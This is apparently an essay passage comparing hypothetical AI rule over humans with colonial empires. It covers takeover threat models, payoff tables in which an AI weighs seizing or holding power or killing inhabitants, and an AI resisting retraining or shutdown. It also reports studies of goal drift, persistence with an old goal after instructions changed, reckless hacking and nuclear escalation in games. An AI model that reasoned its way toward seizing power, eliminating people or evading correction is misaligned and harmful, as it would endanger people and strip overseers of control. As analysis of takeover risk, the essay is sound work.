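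*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats this argument and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It overstates the case by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for the two Gulf monarchies, whose rulers have spent a good deal of oil money on citizens while giving them little say in government. Their example suggests that a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still look after them, perhaps to keep them quiet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over the future.

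An AI controller with enough robots would need human supporters even less than a dictator would, because no human would have to give the orders. But until it had those robots, it would rely on people to mine copper and repair power lines, and they could refuse. During that time, Robinson's theory would apply to it as it did to the British in India.

### An AI controller as a settler

Politicians in Paris could argue about whether Algeria was worth the money because losing it didn't threaten France itself. An AI controller's data centers, power stations and chip factories would probably be located among the people it ruled. If those people regained power, they could switch it off, retrain it or build a rival. Both sides would have everything at stake, and the controller, unlike France, would have nowhere safe to withdraw to if it decided the war was too expensive.

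This makes an AI controller more like Mack's settlers than like the government at home. Like them, it could have reason to keep fighting even when it is very unlikely to win.

Rhodesia's settlers had weaknesses that an AI might not share. They were so few that they depended on black soldiers and South Africa's support, and families could emigrate. An AI controller could increase its numbers by copying itself, and copies with the same goal would have no farms or sons to worry about.

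In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman suggests that AI systems might not care much about the survival of individual copies, since training constantly creates and destroys them. The loss of a thousand copies would then be a direct cost in Mack's sense, with none of the grief and anger at home that made dead soldiers politically important. AI controllers would also have no voters, whose tolerance for wars fought by machines worried Caverley.

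An AI controller might accept a bargain like the one that let white South Africans keep their homes, if people could guarantee that they would leave it running. The guarantee would be hard to believe, because people who had just escaped its control would have strong reasons to retrain it or shut it down. White South Africans also kept most of the country's wealth, which gave them some protection that didn't depend on promises.

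An AI controller might eventually be able to move to space or to remote sites that needed no human help. That would give it something like a home country, but the people it left behind could build a competitor that threatened it, whereas France never had to worry that an independent Algeria would conquer it.

### Leaving or using more force

When ruling a colony became too great a burden, governments could usually leave. They could also have used more force, and sometimes they did. Shulman argues in the same interview that American technology could destroy any fixed position in Vietnam or Afghanistan, and that the army failed to suppress the insurgents because of ethical, legal and reputational limits. An AI without those limits could track every person through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones and kill or capture anyone who rebelled. He thinks an insurgency against it would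 fail.

The Soviet war in Afghanistan suggests that Shulman gives too much weight to scruples. Soviet forces bombed villages, and the war drove millions of Afghans out of the country, but the rebels still held most of the land. The Soviet army couldn't find the rebels among the population or close the border. The surveillance Shulman describes would solve the problem of finding them, so his conclusion may hold for a powerful AI even if his explanation of the earlier wars is incomplete.

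Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, raised another reason why colonizers held back. Much of a territory's value lay in the people who grew its crops and paid its taxes, so killing them would have destroyed what the ruler wanted. An AI with its own workforce would not have this reason to spare the people it ruled.

The same issue divides the commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay arguing that robot soldiers and automated industry could free governments from needing popular support. One commenter says that no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another notes that the disagreement is then about how willing the ruler is to do that. The objection holds for a ruler who needs or cares about the inhabitants, but any other ruler would have a reason to remove them.

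In an invented example, a territory yields 10 a year, but resistance has raised the cost of governing it to 12. The rulers could kill or expel the inhabitants, which would cost the equivalent of 3 a year and destroy whatever part of the yield depends on them. They could also leave, with no further cost or yield.

| | Colonial ruler | AI controller with its own robots |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the yield that depends on the inhabitants | 8 | 2 |
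| Result of governing as before | −2 | −2 |
| Result of leaving | 0 | 0 |
| Result of killing or expelling the inhabitants | −1 | 5 |

Resistance has made ordinary rule harder by the same amount in both cases, but the colonial ruler does best by leaving, while the AI controller does best by using extreme force. Australia and North America were closer to the AI controller's case, because settlers there wanted land more than labor.

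In the table, the AI controller places no value on human life. If it counted mass killing as a loss of more than 5, it too would prefer to leave. Even a fairly weak concern for people could change the outcome, so the dispute over how far AI values will differ from human ones matters a great deal.

A controller that wanted neither to leave nor to kill could watch people permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case of assigning one AI system of roughly human ability to each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power for one such system cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at the slower rate, the annual cost would still exceed world output in 2022. At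 the faster rate, it would be about $2.3 trillion, or about 2 percent of world output, a smaller share than France spent on its empire between 1946 and 1962.

Britain governed its African colonies with very few officials, and a dominant institution probably wouldn't need one watcher for each person either. Finnveden and his coauthors think it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space, though they are unsure what hackers could do to such a centralized world. People could be free in most other respects, so giving up control would save the controller little effort.

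## The view that AI controllers would still face costs, divisions and changes of aim

Most arguments that AI rule would be permanent concern a controller that nobody could challenge. Near-peer AI, which would be stronger than human institutions in some respects but not overwhelmingly superior, would have less freedom. It might need people's work, be vulnerable to their resistance or have to deal with rival AI systems. The philosophers Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, and Carlsmith, in more recent essays, examine how such limits would affect an AI's choices. Neither was writing about decolonization, so the parallels with empires are inferences from their work.

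### Having power without ruling people

Bales separates the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, but everyone else gains too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things, since money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. It doesn't follow that people would lose power, so anyone who predicts that they will has to explain why an AI would seek power over them.

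Bales gives two reasons why an AI might disempower people. It might want their labor, and it might want to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons apply only within a range of ability that he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker AI couldn't rule, and a much stronger one would gain little from human work and have little to fear from human anger. In a footnote he suggests that disempowerment might be temporary, because an AI that passed through this zone might lose interest in people and leave them alone. This is the closest his paper comes to decolonization, though the colonial powers left when control became too expensive or unpleasant, while this AI would leave because it no longer had a reason to control people.

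Whether an AI left people alone would depend on its goals. A system with a narrow goal, such as giving advice on one stock trade within the next minute, needs few resources. One that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, might take the land and energy people need without giving them any orders. Settlers in colonial Australia similarly took Aboriginal people's land, often without needing their labour.

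Bales also imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy, perhaps because human weapons make attacking Earth too risky. People would run their own affairs but have almost no influence over civilization as a whole. He considers the existing arguments that AI will have such extreme abilities and ambitions speculative, and he leaves open how likely radical disempowerment is.

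### When taking power is risky

Carlsmith now thinks some of his earlier work was too vague about an AI's incentives. An AI with some reason to seek power may have better reasons not to. He compares its best plan for seizing power with its best peaceful plan. The AI's choice depends on how satisfied it would be with the peaceful plan, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. His human example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the payment system, with an even chance of success. Even if it worked, she would have to lie, steal and live abroad under a false name.

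Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple version is easy to write. Let S be the value of the peaceful plan, A the value of holding power, I the AI's dislike of the methods, F the loss from failing and p the chance of success. Seizing power is then worthwhile only if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S.

The values in the table are invented.

| The AI's choice | S | A | I | F | It acts if its chance of success exceeds |
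|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize power | 60 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 79% |
| Seize power when people treat it better | 80 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 93% |
| Seize power and share it with an equal partner | 60 | 50 | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Keep power it already has | 20 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 47% |

If takeover is certain to succeed and the AI can choose among many methods, F no longer matters and the AI can probably find a method it doesn't mind. It then only needs to prefer power slightly, so an A of 61 would be enough. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover depend heavily on this extreme case. He also points out that what the AI gains depends on how it takes over. Someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom might not want it if getting it meant destroying it with nuclear weapons.

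The last row of the table goes beyond Carlsmith's discussion to an AI that already holds power. S is only 20 because people might retrain or shut down an AI that gave up power. The AI has also already done most of what it disliked doing. It would need a 79 percent chance of success to attempt a takeover but only a 47 percent chance of survival to hold on to power. So Carlsmith's argument offers more hope of deterring a takeover than of ending one.

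One reader of an earlier version of the framework objected that most people already live among others whose values they don't share, and seldom try to overthrow them. The reader also expected AI systems to acquire most of the world's wealth lawfully. That would be less violent, but since it would involve no occupation, people couldn't end it by making occupation expensive.

### The cost of control

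In the earlier calculation, another year of war was worthwhile only while q × V exceeded c. An AI controller would not face taxpayers' complaints about c, but guards, cameras and computing time would still use resources it could put toward its other aims.

Bales argues that an AI might gain more from trade than from force. Countries often pay for one another's labor rather than seize it, because war is expensive even for the winner. People could retaliate against an AI that used force, with help from whatever AI systems they still controlled. In an invented example, human labor is worth 20 a year to an AI. It could pay wages of 12 and keep 8, or spend 8 on forcing people to work and keep 12, at the risk of a revolt that would cost it 100. Force is better only if the yearly chance of such a revolt is below 4 percent, so people would get wages largely because they could still do damage.

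Bales discusses human labor, but the same reasoning applies to chips and electricity, because an AI can copy itself only onto hardware that someone has built and keeps powered.

People wouldn't necessarily be free if an AI traded with them instead of ruling them. Bales mentions critics who see the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road program as ways to exert power over other countries. An AI that found direct rule too expensive might prefer informal control, as Dutch firms accepted a treaty with Indonesia instead of colonial government.

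If machines could run and rebuild the whole supply chain from mines to chip factories without human help, most of this argument would fail. The argument would gain support if an AI system gave up control of something people needed when keeping control began to interfere with the system's main task.

### Rival AI systems

Bales suggests that in a world with several powerful AI systems, people could ally with some of them against others. Systems that cared about people might also build institutions to restrain the rest. Carlsmith notes that an AI that needs partners with different values must expect a smaller share of power, as in the third row of the table. He thinks such coalitions have had too little attention.

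The comparison with Mack's divided metropole holds only if AI systems disagree about whether to rule people at all. French politicians argued over whether to keep Algeria, but rival AI systems might disagree only about which of them should rule. Even if some wanted to withdraw, Spruyt's theory of vetoes suggests that the others could block it.

If AI systems from different developers, with different goals, reported or obstructed one another's attempts to control people, that would be good evidence for this analogue. Having several systems would offer little protection if they regularly colluded.

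### The Mamluks of Egypt

A humorous online essay compares AI takeover with the rise of the Mamluks, slave soldiers who took over Egypt in 1250. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, many of them Turkic, trained them for ten to fifteen years, converted them to Islam and freed them. Mamluks could not found dynasties because their sons were barred from becoming Mamluks and their land went back to the state when they died.

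Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who distrusted his own relatives, bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. In 1249 a crusade led by the French king Louis IX landed in Egypt. The sultan died during the campaign, and his widow hid his death while the Mamluks defeated the crusaders. When the sultan's son arrived to claim the throne, he threatened to purge the Mamluk commanders, so the Mamluks killed him. They then took over the buying and training of new Mamluks, and ruled Egypt and Syria for 267 years.

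The essay concludes that servants who are loyal at first may not stay loyal. To take over, the Mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and stick together in a crisis; they didn't need superhuman intelligence. The essay adds, half in jest, that the takeover turned out well because the Mamluks stopped the Mongols and made Cairo one of the richest cities of its time.

One commenter objected that an AI regime could last even longer than the Mamluks' did, because the Ottomans brought down the Mamluks from outside and an AI that controlled all research could stop people from inventing new weapons. This commenter thought the AI might eventually run out of resources while people survived, but another replied that a planet without enough energy for AI would hardly support people either. A third pointed out that the Mamluks had a practical reason to want a thriving society, while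 AI systems that didn't need people would have to care about them for their own sake. Another asked whether there would be one AI or many, and quoted a Thai proverb that when elephants fight, the grass gets trampled.

The essay's own figures are evidence against the hope that division among rulers frees the people they rule. The Mamluks had 47 sultans, who lasted less than six years each on average, and new sultans regularly replaced their predecessors' men with their own, yet Egyptians remained under Mamluk rule throughout. Like settlers, the Mamluks lived in the country they governed.

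### Human backers

A state or company that ruled people through AI would have something much closer to a metropole. *All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, considers whether "a country of geniuses in a data center" would be ruled by the company that owned the building or by the AI itself. It warns that power may become concentrated by default, but maintains that people, institutions and legislators can still choose otherwise. It doesn't discuss how they might withdraw support from a system already in use.

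Employees have sometimes changed their companies' decisions about AI. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then brought him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In both cases the company needed its employees, and it would need them less if AI did most of their work.

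Investors could refuse to pay for more data centers, but a company that already controlled a profitable territory might not need their money. Voters could elect a government that promised to end the program, though Caverley's work suggests they would be slow to do so if machines did the policing and few voters bore the cost.

The clearest support for this analogue would come from a government or company ending AI-run control over a population because of an election, a strike or a loss of funding, while the system still worked. If most of the organisation's human staff left and the control continued unchanged, the comparison with a metropole would no longer hold. If the AI itself held power, its former backers could withdraw their support without effect.

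### Retraining, drift and reflection

Soviet leaders' loss of belief changed what they were willing to defend, and an AI's aims might change too. People could retrain it, but only if they still had access to it. Retraining would work best where people ruled through AI and a new government could order it. An AI that held power itself would have strong reason to prevent retraining.

An AI controller's aims might also drift without anyone intending it. Carlsmith lists coherence over time among the conditions for a successful takeover, since an AI that drops its plan halfway would fail. People often lack this coherence, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and soon stop. An AI that meant to rule for decades would have to keep to its aims throughout.

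A change in an AI controller's aims wouldn't necessarily favor the people it rules. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, discuss "intrinsification", in which an AI begins to value for its own sake something it first pursued as a means. An AI that took power to finish some other project could come to value power itself in this way, and keep it after the project was done.

A third possibility is that reflection could change an AI's aims. Bales mentions the idea that any system capable of seizing power might also be capable of thinking about its reasons, and might come to care about human flourishing, but he sets it aside without defending it. An AI could fully understand a moral argument and still have no motive to act on it.

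This analogue would gain support if an AI system dropped a harmful goal after long reflection, without new instructions, and did so again when researchers reworded the arguments. Systems that recognized that the arguments were strong but kept pursuing the goal would be evidence against it.

### How well present AI systems keep to a goal

Arike and colleagues had four AI models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions to either maximize profits or minimize carbon emissions. The models then received news stories and emails from colleagues and stakeholders that encouraged the other goal. The best model kept almost perfectly to its original goal over more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, in the hardest setting, but all four drifted to some degree. They drifted less when the instructions were blunter, and more after pursuing a temporary goal for a long time.

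Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. None of these drifted noticeably in 30 steps, though an older model they included for comparison did. The researchers then let the newer models take over from the older one after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, including some whose messages showed that they had identified the right goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

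In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to favor low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though a version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. An AI controller's successor might likewise read the record of earlier decisions and continue the policy, as Caetano continued Salazar's wars.

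More recent models also keep to their tasks well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built three-dimensional computer games from scratch, typically taking between 2.6 and 7.9 hours depending on the model. Judging by their logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal, although the best scored only 65 out of 100 on whether the games worked as specified. Persistence is weaker in some other settings. *Push Your Agent* (2026) finds that even strong agents struggle to keep going until they have completed a large, explicitly counted number of items. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away stock, and the business went broke.

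In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests and showed "recklessness", which it defines as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

We can learn little from these results about holding power for years. In the stock-trading test, each step stands for three months, so 30 steps represent seven and a half years of decisions, but the model runs for far less time than that. Menon and colleagues ran each test ten times, which gives 300 steps per model. A model with a 1 percent chance of losing its goal at each step would still have about a one in 20 chance of keeping it through all 300 steps, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of keeping it through 1,000.

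*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds much stronger evidence that agents can complete limited tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. Researchers don't agree on how to measure drift, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). In nearly all these tests, the model has to keep to a goal that a person has just given it, so the tests don't show how firmly it would hold an aim of its own.

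### Whether models back down in a crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to testing resolve. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was "Return to Start Line", which they chose 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated 25 percent of the time, but only 18 percent of the time when the weapons were actually used. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession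 as disastrous for their reputation. The second explanation means that they assigned a very high value to B, the loss from backing down, in the earlier inequality.

GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. In one game against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. So the same model could seem willing to lose territory or to use nuclear weapons to keep it, depending on the scenario.

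The matches between copies also bear on whether AI systems would divide. When two copies of Claude led opposing countries, nuclear weapons were used by the fourth turn. Their shared origin didn't make them cooperate, but Payne had assigned them to opposite sides, and they might have behaved differently if free to choose.

The lack of concessions is striking, but the scenarios encouraged it. Some included warnings that backing down would lead other allies to defect or that an opportunity might not come again. Small changes in a question can also greatly affect the answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and asked every version of each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear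 threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

Payne's games also left out most of what wore down the colonial powers. The models did not have to answer to conscripts' families or pay to hold a rebellious province year after year. Most of the games ended when one side won outright, before it would have had to rule the territory it had conquered.
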